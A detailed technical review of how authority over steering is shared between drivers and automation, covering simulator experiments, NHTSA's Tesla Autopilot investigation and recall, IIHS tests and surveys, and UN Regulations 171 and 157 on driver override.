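These drivers could see why the car was swerving and had been told that the automation would always help. Even so, 23 percent of correct swerves with the soft motor ended in a collision. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to startled drivers fighting the wheel, but the motor's softness may also have contributed. The simulated tyres pulled the wheel back toward center. By the spring formula, the soft motor would have reached only three-quarters of its target angle even with nobody touching the wheel, compared with nine-tenths for the stiff motor.

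The false swerves showed that a driver can have final authority over the steering and still be unable to use it within a second. The disconnected drivers could not counter them at all. Those with the stiff motor could in principle have overpowered it, but seven of the eight crashed. They reported that they had recognized the failure but could not overcome the motor in time.

When the automation did nothing, all three groups were steering an ordinary car, so any difference between them would have to come from habits formed in earlier trials. Disconnected drivers reported waiting for the automation to act. However, with eight drivers in each group, the differences were not significant.

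Which design is safest depends on how often a swerve is false. Let p be the proportion of swerves that are false, and treat the observed collision rates as exact. With the driver disconnected, the chance that a swerve ends in a collision is p, since every false swerve does and no correct one does. With the soft motor it is

0.227·(1 − p) + 0.375·p

Disconnecting the driver is safer when p is below about 0.27, and the soft motor is safer above that value. The stiff motor is never the best of the three. Each failure rate comes from eight drivers, so the threshold is only rough. Even a car that rarely swerves at nothing could exceed it, because real emergencies are also rare. In a hypothetical case where a car meets one emergency and swerves at nothing once in every 100,000 kilometres, half of its swerves are false.

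Heesen, Dziennus and colleagues (2014), in *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance*, tried to get the benefits of both designs in a real car on a test track. Their steer-by-wire system temporarily disconnected the driver, who could override it by steering against the swerve beyond a set threshold. Even with this override, the trade-off remained. Among 45 participants, drivers with this system avoided the obstacle better than those whose wheel stayed connected, but were less able to counter a false swerve. Track tests like this one are uncommon, and most studies of shared control use simulators, according to the review by Marcano and colleagues.

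### Automation that detects the road edge but not the obstacle

Automation can react correctly to one hazard while missing another. In *Road-Departure Prevention in an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Situation* (2014), Katzourakis, de Winter and colleagues had 30 people steer sharply left around a block of pylons at 50 km/h and stay on a road six metres wide. The software, which had no information about the pylons, predicted the car's position 0.7 seconds ahead and acted if the car was about to leave the road.

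| Help from the software | Runs that left the road | Runs that hit a pylon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 29.5% |
| Torque on the steering wheel | 57.5% | 20.3% |
| Direct control of the road wheels | 0.95% | 43.3% |
| Both | 0.48% | 44.4% |

The torque changed how hard drivers pushed but had no significant effect on the wheel's angle or the car's path. Katzourakis and colleagues suggest that people in an emergency carry out a planned movement and pay little attention to what they feel through the wheel. They also concede that their torque may have been too weak. They had rejected stronger settings because drivers in preliminary tests found them authoritarian.

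Direct control of the road wheels almost eliminated road departures, but it sent more cars into the pylons. A driver who swerves left normally steers back to the right a moment later. The software was already turning the road wheels to the right, so when some drivers added their usual turn, the car went too far and hit the pylons. On this explanation, these drivers expected the steering to respond as it does in an ordinary car and weren't resisting the automation.

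Adding torque at the steering wheel to let drivers feel the software's actions did not reduce these collisions. The direct feedback that Abbink and colleagues ask for is of little use to a driver who has no time to interpret it.

### Adjusting authority to the driver's grip

The trade-off between stiff and soft steering would disappear if the car could tell a driver who resists for a good reason from one who is startled. Izadi and Ghasemi (2022), in *Quantifying the performance of an adaptive haptic shared control paradigm*, used the driver's grip on the wheel as a sign of determination. Their software yields to the driver when the grip is firm and takes over when it is loose.

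It first places the measured grip force G on a scale from 0 to 1, using the driver's own weakest and strongest grip:

g = (G − G_min) / (G_max − G_min)

The value of g then sets how much weight the software gives to the driver's intended steering angle and to its own.

| Grip g | Weight on driver's angle, w_h | Weight on automation's angle, w_a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
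| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The weights do not blend the two angles directly. The software looks a short time ahead and adjusts the motor's stiffness and damping to keep a total cost low. In outline, the cost is

J = ∫ ( w_h·‖θ_h − θ‖ + w_a·‖θ_a − θ‖ + w_T·‖T‖ ) dt

where θ_h, θ_a and θ are the same angles as in the spring model and T is the conflict torque. A firm grip makes departures from the driver's angle expensive, so the motor softens.

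Twenty-seven people tested the system in a simulator at 13 metres per second (47 km/h), with ten obstacles a run, all of them detectable by both parties. As each obstacle approached, the screen told the driver which side to pass on and whether to grip the wheel tightly or loosely. At six of the ten, the automation steered to the other side. For comparison, the drivers also used two versions with fixed weights, one giving 0.9 to the driver's angle and the other giving 0.9 to the automation's. Izadi's dissertation gives these numbers of collisions:

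| Situation (obstacles per version) | Favors driver | Adapts to grip | Favors automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same side, firm grip (108) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Same side, loose grip (108) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposite sides, firm grip (162) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Opposite sides, loose grip (162) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| All (540) | 12 | 6 | 15 |

The dissertation lists a total of four collisions (0.7 percent) for the adaptive version, but the entries add up to six (1.1 percent). It also reports the adaptive version's advantage as highly significant, which is hard to reconcile with such small counts. The version favoring the driver had twelve collisions, and if the two versions were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as six and twelve would occur about one time in four. The adaptive version also did better on other measures. Drivers began to turn earlier and strayed less from the centerline. Peak conflict torque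 was 14 percent lower than in the version favoring the automation, though it was lowest in the version favoring the driver.

The adaptive version did worst when driver and automation chose opposite sides and the driver's grip was loose. These drivers intended to pass on a particular side, but the software treated their loose grip as a sign that they would follow, and steered toward the other side. Five collisions are too few to show that the adaptive version was worse than the others here, but the result is what one would expect from its rule.

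### What a firm grip indicates

Yielding to a firm grip makes sense only if drivers who grip firmly tend to be right, which the experiment could not test. Drivers gripped as the screen told them to, and passing the obstacle on either side was safe, so no driver held on firmly to a mistaken plan. The software also calculated the driver's intended steering angle from a path on the side that the screen had assigned, so it did not have to infer that angle from the driver's steering.

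The 19 Active Safety collisions in *Who's the Boss?* are a harder case. The experiment did not measure grip, but drivers who held the wheel against a stiff motor were presumably gripping it hard, so a car that yielded to a firm grip would have given way to them even though they were wrong.

Grip also seems to rise with stress. In *Grip Force on Steering Wheel as a Measure of Stress* (Sahar, Elbaum and colleagues, 2021), young men drove a real car at 50 or 60 km/h and braked for a stop sign over distances of 15 to 40 metres. Their grip force correlated with heart rate and its variability, which are common measures of stress. Some of the extra grip may have been bracing, since hard braking throws the driver forward. Either way, it did not indicate a sound decision about where to steer. *Mapping Grip Force Characteristics in the Measurement of Stress in Driving* traces this line of research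 to anecdotes about combat pilots who clutch the controls until their fingers turn pale.

Even a calm person may tighten their grip either because the task has become harder and they want more help, or because the guidance is wrong and they want less, as Smisek, Mugge and colleagues point out in *Haptic guidance on demand* (2017). They had eight people use a motorized handle to keep a dot on a winding track. They compared guidance that weakened as the grip tightened with guidance that strengthened.

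When the guidance aimed at a false track, the weakening version lost about 2 N·m per radian of stiffness, within a range of 0.5 to 5, and participants had to push less than with the strengthening version. When the guidance was correct but a force like a gust of wind pushed the handle aside, the weakening version still lost about 1 N·m per radian, although more help would have been useful. The participants knew how each version worked and which disturbance to expect, so they could use their grip as a deliberate control. The results therefore support using grip as an override that drivers have learned more than they support using it to infer what an unprepared driver intends.

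There is somewhat more support for letting the automation lead when the driver's grip is loose. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) reports that distracted drivers tended to relax their grip and follow guidance of fixed strength. Compared with fixed guidance, guidance that adapted to signals from the forearm muscles lowered workload and the risk of leaving the lane for both distracted and attentive drivers. An earlier experiment, *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020), found the same advantages during a double lane change for guidance that weakened as the driver's grip tightened. Neither comparison required the guidance to override a driver who was firmly steering into danger.

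Bhardwaj and colleagues propose making stiffness also depend on the automation's confidence, so that the motor is stiffer when the software assigns a higher confidence to a threat. This would help with doubtful detections, but it would make matters worse when the software assigns high confidence to an obstacle that does not exist, because the motor would be stiffest just when the driver needed to overpower it.

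## Tesla Autopilot's steering override and cars that let the driver steer along

On public roads, unlike in a simulator, investigators have to reconstruct a conflict over the steering wheel from logs and video. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, did this for crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead. Tesla classifies the combination as Level 2, so the driver must watch the road throughout. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) is the closing summary of investigation EA22002, which covered just over two million cars. It concludes that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but had only weak controls to keep them attentive. The steering override was part of this problem.

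### What happened when a driver steered

Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to steer by hand, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). If the driver's torque exceeded the override threshold, Autosteer switched off, but cruise control could stay on. The driver had to switch Autosteer back on to restore lane centering.

The other makers' Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centering while the driver steered, then restored it automatically. This is a form of cooperative steering, in which lane centering either stays on while the driver steers or comes back by itself afterward. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, which a Level 2 system depends on them to do.

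### How one threshold can fail in two ways

NHTSA gives no figure for Autopilot's threshold, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose Autosteer switches off at 2 N·m and its motor resists with 0.4 N·m for every degree the wheel turns away from the software's target.

A driver about to pass a wide truck wants to move half a metre to the left within the lane. Turning the wheel 3 degrees takes 1.2 N·m, which is below the 2 N·m threshold for switching Autosteer off, so Autosteer keeps pulling to the right. As the car moves away from the center, the software's target steering angle moves further right and the driver has to push harder. When the wheel is 5 degrees from the target, the torque reaches the threshold and Autosteer switches off. The driver is still pushing but the motor no longer resists, so the car may move further left than intended. The driver has to correct this, pass the truck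 without help, and then switch Autosteer on again. After a few such episodes, it is easier to leave the wheel alone and trust the car to pass the truck.

Another driver reaches for a bag on the back seat with one hand still on the wheel and briefly pulls the wheel with 2.2 N·m of torque, which also switches Autosteer off. Neither the wheel's resistance nor the trouble of switching Autosteer back on deterred the driver, who did not mean to steer. Cruise control still holds the speed and the car feels much as it did before, so nobody is steering unless the driver notices a signal that Autosteer is off.

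The car can then drift out of its lane quickly. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car pointing one degree away from the lane's direction moves sideways at about half a metre per second. A typical car in the middle of a typical lane has about 0.9 metres between its side and the line, so it begins to cross the line after about 1.7 seconds.

As with the pothole and the knee, no single threshold suits both drivers. Both failures are worse here because a half-second push that crosses the threshold turns off lane centering until the driver restores it, even if the driver doesn't know it is off.

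### What the crash records show

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. For the 446 that occurred between January 2018 and August 2022, investigators used onboard video, data recorders and vehicle logs. The other 510, up to August 2023, were reported under an NHTSA order that requires carmakers to report crashes involving driving automation. Investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts of these crashes and had video and logs for only some.

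| Type of crash | Detailed analysis | Supplemental analysis | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Inadvertent steering override | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside | 195 | 294 | 489 | 16 |

According to NHTSA, investigators excluded crashes when the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. In the table, the excluded crashes include 75 that involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, a separate and more capable Tesla system. Crashes involving inadvertent overrides made up 12 percent of all the crashes and 24 percent of the 467 that remained after the exclusions.

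In these crashes, the driver appeared to have switched off Autosteer unintentionally or unknowingly while cruise control stayed on. NHTSA describes two ways this happened. Some drivers exceeded the override threshold, and their cars drifted out of the lane. Others steered intermittently, enough to change the car's heading, and their cars generally ran off the road without first hitting another vehicle. Of the 55 crashes examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. None of the 111 crashes was fatal, and the detailed analysis records one injury.

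The override cannot be the whole explanation, because a drift that lasts several seconds on a clear road should be easy to correct. NHTSA names driver disengagement, coupled with Autopilot's design, as the key contributor. An attentive driver would usually have steered back, and a different design might have kept lane centering on for an inattentive one. The records do not show how much of the blame belongs to each.

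The frontal crashes give stronger evidence of inattention. In 59 of the 109 that NHTSA could time, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Across 135 incidents with usable data, 78 percent of drivers steered only in the last second or not at all, and 82 percent braked that late or not at all. The steering wheel's resistance does not explain the lack of earlier braking, because the brake pedal does not push back, so most of these drivers had probably not seen the hazard.

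The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla's cars report a crash only if they have a cellular connection and the antenna still works, and Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar explosive safety device. According to NHTSA, airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. A car that drifts off the road and scrapes a barrier may therefore never appear in the data. The investigators found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had missed.

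Most of the other makers that NHTSA questioned depend largely on customers' claims to learn about crashes, so they may miss more crashes than Tesla does. NHTSA thought this did not fully explain the difference in crash reports, but chose not to base its findings on a simple comparison of rates. It gave no figures for inadvertent overrides in other makers' cars, or for how often Tesla drivers accidentally overrode Autosteer without harm. The 111 crashes are evidence that the failure occurs on real roads, but they are not enough to determine how many a cooperative design would have prevented.

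### A test for cooperative steering

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US insurers, has a test for cooperative steering. Its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) describes a maneuver much like the first driver's above. On a straight road with lane centering on, the driver gently steers to one side until the front wheel is within 30 centimetres of the line, holds the car there for at least five seconds, and then lets go. The rating depends on what lane centering does during and after the maneuver.

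| Rating | What lane centering does | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Stays on throughout, though it may weaken while the driver steers | 0 |
| Acceptable | Suspends, returns by itself within three seconds, and the car clearly signals the change | 3 |
| Marginal | Suspends and returns within three seconds without a clear signal | 6 |
| Poor | Switches off until the driver reactivates it | 10 |

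A system can collect at most nine penalty points and still earn a good overall rating, so a poor result here rules out a good rating. Driver monitoring counts for more, with up to 30 points.

IIHS justifies the criterion by arguing that switching off may discourage drivers from staying physically involved. The test therefore covers only deliberate steering, and designs that do well in it may handle accidental steering differently. If a careless pull points the car one degree away from its lane, a system that resumes three seconds later would do so with the car almost 0.7 metres over the line, while a system that stayed on would have been steering back the whole time. In this case, an "acceptable" system might do little better than Autopilot, except that it would still help the driver if there was nothing to hit in the next lane.

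### What owners said they would do

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports an online survey of 1,260 people who regularly used partial automation in their own Ford, General Motors (GM), Nissan/Infiniti or Tesla. When the driver steered within the lane, two of the four systems stayed on and two stopped centering the car.

| | Driver must keep hands on the wheel | Hands-free driving allowed in some conditions |
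|---|---|---|
| Lane centering stays on | Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Ford BlueCruise |
| Lane centering stops | Tesla Autopilot | GM Super Cruise |

GM's system can resume by itself, sometimes after a lag, but only once the driver has steered back to the middle of the lane and stopped steering. IIHS classifies it as noncooperative. IIHS therefore defines "cooperative" more narrowly than NHTSA's comparison would suggest, since NHTSA contrasted Tesla with systems that suspended and then restored lane centering.

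Each owner first watched a video of the test maneuver and said how their own system would respond to it. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) reports that most owners in all four groups thought their system was cooperative, which means most Tesla and GM owners were wrong. One possible reason for the Tesla owners' mistake is that cruise control stays on after an override, so a driver could easily think Autopilot is still working. Owners who seldom steer while the system is on would also have had little chance to learn how it responds.

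The owners then watched highway scenes filmed from the driver's position in a car of the make they owned, with the automation visibly on. The first showed a clear road. In the second, a pickup towing an SUV on a trailer drove in the lane to their right, with its left tyres touching the lane line, and their car passed it. In the third, the pickup and trailer wove in and out of their lane before their car passed. After each scene, IIHS asked owners whether they would steer to one side of their lane and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

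| Owners of cooperative systems compared with the others | Clear road | Steady pickup | Weaving pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would steer to one side | 36% more likely | 26% more likely | 29% more likely |
| Would keep hands off the wheel | Similar | 40% less likely | 48% less likely |

These are relative differences. If a hypothetical 50 percent of the Tesla and GM owners would have kept their hands off the wheel beside the steady pickup, about 30 percent of the Ford and Nissan owners would have.

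Each group contains one system that allows hands-free driving and one that forbids it, so permission to let go of the wheel does not by itself explain the difference between the groups. But each group has only two makes, so the difference could come from anything else that sets Tesla and GM owners apart from Ford and Nissan owners. For example, people who want a car to do most of the driving may choose a Tesla for that reason, and they might be slower to take the wheel regardless of how the car responded to their steering.

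The groups gave similar answers about their hands on the clear road, which counts against one group just being lazier about holding the wheel. The groups could still differ in how they react to danger or how much they trust the car to handle it.

Selection could also have happened after purchase, because IIHS surveyed only regular users. Drivers who like to adjust their position in the lane may stop using a system that switches off whenever they do, leaving those who rarely want to steer. This would produce the same survey result even if the design had never changed anyone's habits.

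The answers are also only statements of intent. Nobody watching a video is at risk, has to push against a motor, or is looking at a phone when the pickup begins to weave. Wanting to sound responsible would probably lead more people in both groups to say they would take the wheel, which would raise both groups' figures more than it would change the gap between them. It is harder to guess whether the gap would be as large on the road.

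Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggested to IIHS that drivers may become less willing to intervene because repeatedly reactivating the system is a nuisance. This doesn't fit well with the finding that most of them believed their system stayed on. Mueller suggests that the design may influence drivers implicitly, regardless of how they think it works. That could happen if drivers form habits from repeated small annoyances that they never put into words, but the survey did not measure how often owners had experienced an override. An experiment in which the same people drove with both designs for a few weeks would test the explanation much better.

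IIHS published its rating criterion eight months before the survey results appeared, so it had adopted the criterion on other grounds. The survey gives the criterion some support but does not prove that it works.

### Nudging the wheel without watching the road

Autopilot also used torque on the wheel to check that drivers were paying attention, and it relied entirely on this method until it began to use a cabin camera. If the torque sensor detected no hands for a short time, the car displayed a prompt to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, the warnings became louder and more insistent, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

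IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how 14 people new to partial automation responded to these warnings over a month in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. IIHS conducted the study with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The drivers covered a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. During about half of the warnings, they had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently weren't turning it enough for the sensor to register.

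Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 percent, while the rate at which they escalated fell by 64 percent. Drivers had learned to wait for the reminder and then answer it in time, usually by nudging the wheel. They also became less attentive. Around the reminders, they more often looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things, and they let go of the wheel sooner after a reminder stopped.

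The percentages are rough because there were only 14 drivers, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The pattern still makes sense because the sensor measures force, which a driver can apply without looking up, and an attentive driver with a light grip may apply none. Since so many warnings reached people who already had a hand on the wheel, drivers had good reason to treat them as a cue to apply torque. IIHS president David Harkey said similarly that people trained to equate attention with nudging the wheel will nudge the wheel.

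Drivers using other companies' systems can be inattentive too. In a separate study of 29 people who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, IIHS found that they ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving unaided. Drivers in one group were distracted more than 30 percent of the time. A more cooperative override might not keep such drivers' eyes on the road.

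The attention check also required drivers to apply enough torque to avoid a warning, but not so much that they triggered the override and switched Autosteer off. A driver responding to a reminder might not be looking at the road and could clumsily push the wheel past the override threshold. This is a plausible cause of some of the inadvertent overrides, though NHTSA does not report how many happened when drivers were responding to a reminder.

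Even an object can apply the right amount of torque. In one of its driver-monitoring tests, IIHS straps an ankle weight of up to five pounds to the side of the steering wheel while the driver holds a foam block the size of a phone. If the weight switches the automation off, the tester moves or lightens it until the system stays on. One pound at the side of the rim exerts about 0.9 N·m. To pass, the system must detect within 15 seconds that the driver's hands are off the wheel, which it can hardly do if it measures only torque.

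### What the recall changed

Tesla filed recall 23V838 on December 12, 2023, for all 2,031,220 cars in the investigation. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepts that Autosteer's controls may not be sufficient to prevent misuse in some circumstances. The risks it lists include a driver not recognizing that Autosteer is off. Tesla also states that it did not agree with the regulator's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

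The remedy was a software update in five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the control stalk;
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs away from highways;
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts;
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail the attention checks;
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y.

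Only the first part changes what a steering override does. With the option on, an override switches off cruise control as well as Autosteer. The car then slows noticeably, so the driver should realize that it is no longer steering itself. With the option off, drivers pull the stalk twice to start Autopilot, and cruise control can stay on after an override, as before.

The slowdown addresses the case of the second driver in the earlier example, who does not know that Autosteer is off, but it may not work fast enough. The car in that example reaches the lane line in 1.7 seconds, and van Dintel's distracted drivers took about two seconds to react to an urgent alert. A gentler drift would give the slowdown more time to work.

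The remedy probably makes matters worse for the first driver. The listed changes do not make the wheel easier to turn or restore lane centering automatically, and a driver who steers deliberately now loses cruise control too. Other makers had reduced the harm of an accidental override by making the loss of lane centering temporary. Tesla made the loss easier to notice, which helps an inattentive driver but further inconveniences one who steers on purpose.

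The option was also off by default on cars that received the update in the field. Their owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA found that a driver could change the setting while driving. The agency asked Tesla to explain these choices and to state how many cars had the option enabled each week. Tesla's first response is not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) explains that Tesla had requested confidential treatment for all of it.

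NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent, as remedied by January 2026. Remedied cars have the software, but many may still use the old override.

### The follow-up investigations

NHTSA began to check the remedy on the day it closed the original investigation. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened the new inquiry, cites 20 crashes in updated cars, which NHTSA classed as five inadvertent overrides, nine frontal crashes and six losses of grip. Inadvertent overrides account for a quarter of the crashes, almost the same share as before the recall, but five crashes are far too few to show whether the rate changed. This category covers only crashes in which cruise control stayed on, so the new option was presumably off in all five cars. If so, these crashes show the weakness of making it optional but don't show how well it works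 when switched on.

NHTSA tested the old and new software with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the driver warnings began. Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

Tesla also released updates outside the recall. NHTSA listed one to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning and another to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. It asked why the recall had not included them. Neither update appears to concern the steering override.

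In August 2024, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until September 4 to submit attachments to its answer about these updates. The agency appears not to have published a closing report since then, so whether it considers the remedy adequate seems unsettled as of late 2026.

More recent investigations concern Full Self-Driving. One that began in October 2025 covers traffic violations. The trade publication CBT News listed reports of cars running red lights among NHTSA's active Tesla investigations in spring 2026. Another investigation, which NHTSA (2026) upgraded to an engineering analysis in March, examines how the system detects reduced camera visibility and how it warns the driver.

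The investigation into traffic violations is the most relevant to overrides. In some reported incidents, the car appeared to change lanes into oncoming traffic with little notice or opportunity to intervene, and NHTSA is assessing whether drivers had enough time to respond. Like the simulator drivers who faced false swerves, a driver who needs two seconds to understand what the car is doing may act too late, even if the override takes little force.

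## United Nations rules on when the driver's input wins

NHTSA examined Tesla's override after the cars had been on the road for years. In countries that apply the United Nations' vehicle regulations, including Japan and the members of the European Union, an authority approves each type of car before it goes on sale. The regulations therefore have to specify in advance whether the driver or the automated system prevails when their inputs conflict.

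*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, covers Level 2 driver assistance. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that steers and controls speed at up to 130 km/h. This function works only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

| | Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Regulation 157 (Level 3) |
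|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver, throughout | The car, until the driver takes over |
| Steering input that overrides | Any, with an effort of at most 50 N | One that exceeds a set force and duration |
| Threshold varies with attention | Not required | Required |
| After a steering override | The system may stay active | The system switches off |
| Car may suppress the driver's input | No such exception | Yes, if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision |
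| Switching the system off | Possible at any time | Possible, but the car may delay it during an emergency manoeuvre |

### What 50 newtons means at the wheel

Torque is force times radius, so on a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, 50 N at the rim gives

50 N × 0.19 m = 9.5 N·m

This is about the effort of holding up a five-kilogram weight at the rim. It is nearly five times the 2 N·m that switched off the automation in van Dintel's simulator, and more than the 8 N·m with which the overtaking system of Marcano and colleagues could oppose a driver, so a car can resist the driver's steering quite strongly and still comply.

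The rules cap the force needed to override the steering at 50 N but set no minimum. This protects a driver who means to steer, but it does not prevent accidental overrides. A manufacturer could set the threshold at 0.2 N·m, as George and colleagues did, and a driver's knee could then easily override the steering. Regulators probably set no minimum because they expected a Level 2 driver to be watching the road and able to correct an accidental override. The 111 Autopilot crashes that NHTSA linked to inadvertent overrides show that this does not always happen.

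A limit on force also does not ensure that the driver can act in time. The stiff motor that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested resisted with 0.32 N·m per degree, so under the spring model a driver could turn the wheel 30 degrees from the motor's target before the effort reached 9.5 N·m. Seven of eight drivers still crashed when the motor swerved for no reason. A separate clause of Regulation 171 requires that the system's actions, including those caused by failures, remain controllable given the driver's reaction time. One method it suggests is to limit how strongly the system steers.

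### Steering, braking and accelerating

Under Regulation 171, the system may stay active during an override as long as the driver's input has priority. It may also let the driver make small corrections, such as avoiding a pothole (the regulation's example). The regulation permits cooperative steering but does not require it.

A driver's steering input only has to override the features that steer. The regulation also bars the car from switching automatically to any other system that continuously steers or controls speed, but only when the driver turns the assistance off. These clauses therefore do not prohibit speed control from continuing after a steering override, as it does in Tesla's Autopilot, though the car must show the driver which features are active.

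If the driver brakes harder than the system, speed control stops and cannot resume until the driver takes a separate action, whereas accelerating harder than the system overrides it only temporarily, and it then resumes by itself. UNECE gives no reason for the difference, but a sensible one is that a driver who slows from 100 to 60 km/h has probably seen something ahead, and a car that returned to 100 by itself would speed up toward it. After a burst of acceleration, returning to the set speed usually means slowing down.

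Pressing the accelerator can also affect the steering. The system may no longer assist above the country's maximum speed limit, so a driver who accelerates past that limit could lose lane centering. Manufacturers have to keep this loss controllable, for example by having the system continue to steer while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

### The argument over numbers

In 2016, a draft amendment to the older steering rules, Regulation 79, required designs that suppress "excessive intervention" in the steering, such as excessive torque. OICA, the international association of carmakers, proposed replacing this wording with objective thresholds for the driver's ability to override the system safely, according to *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016), an entry on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs.

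The objection was reasonable, because two laboratories could test the same motor and disagree about whether its torque was excessive, but they should agree about whether an override takes more than 50 N. However, a single limit applies to every driver regardless of strength, and a frail driver may find 45 N hard to apply.

Regulation 157 combines the two approaches. Its threshold must be "reasonable", which is as vague as "excessive", but the manufacturer has to specify a force and a duration. It must also justify them to the technical service, the body that tests the car for the approval authority. This makes the threshold measurable for each model, although two approved models may require quite different forces and durations.

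### Telling a deliberate input from an accident

The threshold in Regulation 157 must also depend on whether the driver is attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or moving their head mainly for the driving task. The regulation does not specify whether attention should raise or lower the threshold, but presumably an attentive driver should need less effort to override the system.

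Suppose a manufacturer requires more than 1.2 N·m for a tenth of a second to override the system when the driver is attentive, and more than 4 N·m for half a second when the driver is not. An attentive driver who sees a pothole and pulls the wheel with 1.5 N·m overrides the car, but a driver who is watching a film and knocks the wheel with a knee at 2.5 N·m does not. No single torque threshold could produce both results, because the accidental knock is stronger than the deliberate pull.

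The rule can still fail. If the driver's knee hits the wheel while the driver is looking ahead, the lower threshold applies and the car gives up control. The higher threshold applies if a passenger shouts a warning and the driver grabs the wheel before looking up. At 130 km/h, the car travels 18 metres in the half second that the driver must keep pushing.

Gaze is also weak evidence that a driver understands the traffic situation. A driver who has just looked up from a film may pass the test without yet knowing where the other cars are. UNECE acknowledges in Regulation 171 that driver monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged in driving.

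Regulation 157 also requires evidence that someone is steering before the system switches off. Braking or accelerating switches the system off only if the driver is holding the wheel. A driver who brakes without holding the wheel can slow the car, but the system keeps steering, and braking beyond a threshold triggers a request to take over. The off switch must be hard to use by accident, for example by needing a double press, and the design must ensure that the driver has control of the steering when the system switches off.

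Once the system is off, the car may not switch automatically to another function that continuously steers or controls speed. This also applies after a steering override, so a Level 3 car may not leave cruise control running, as Autopilot did. With cruise control still on, the driver might not notice that nobody was steering. The car may reduce its steering support gradually, and emergency functions such as automatic braking stay available.

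### When the car may suppress the driver's input

The introduction to United Nations Regulation 157 states that the driver can override the system at any time. But paragraph 6.3.6 allows the car to reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input on any control if it has detected an imminent collision risk due to that input.

The argument for this exception is that the driver may not have been watching the road. A driver who looks up from a film and is startled by a truck in the next lane might steer the wrong way. The car has been tracking the truck, so it probably has better information than the driver. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to have been watching the road, and Regulation 171 contains no equivalent exception.

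The exception applies only if the danger comes from the driver's input, so the car cannot hold its course merely because its own plan is better. If the driver steers out of the lane and nothing is in the way, an input above the threshold prevails. The car must also have detected an imminent collision risk, which the regulation defines as a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. Braking at 5 m/s² is hard braking, though a car on a dry road can usually brake harder.

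For an obstacle straight ahead, the definition translates into a distance. If v is the closing speed, the speed at which the gap shrinks, and brake delay is ignored, the risk becomes imminent at

d = v² / (2 × 5)

| Closing speed | Distance at which the risk is imminent | Time to impact without braking |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 10 m | 1.0 s |
| 60 km/h | 28 m | 1.7 s |
| 130 km/h | 130 m | 3.6 s |

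So "imminent" covers more than the last moment before a crash. A car travelling at 130 km/h toward a stationary object meets the definition from 130 metres away.

A car can apply this test only if its sensors detect far enough ahead. Regulation 157 requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres for systems limited to 60 km/h and 150 metres for those that reach 130 km/h. Both ranges exceed the corresponding distances in the table. Before approval, the technical service checks the declared range in tests, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate that the override functions comply.

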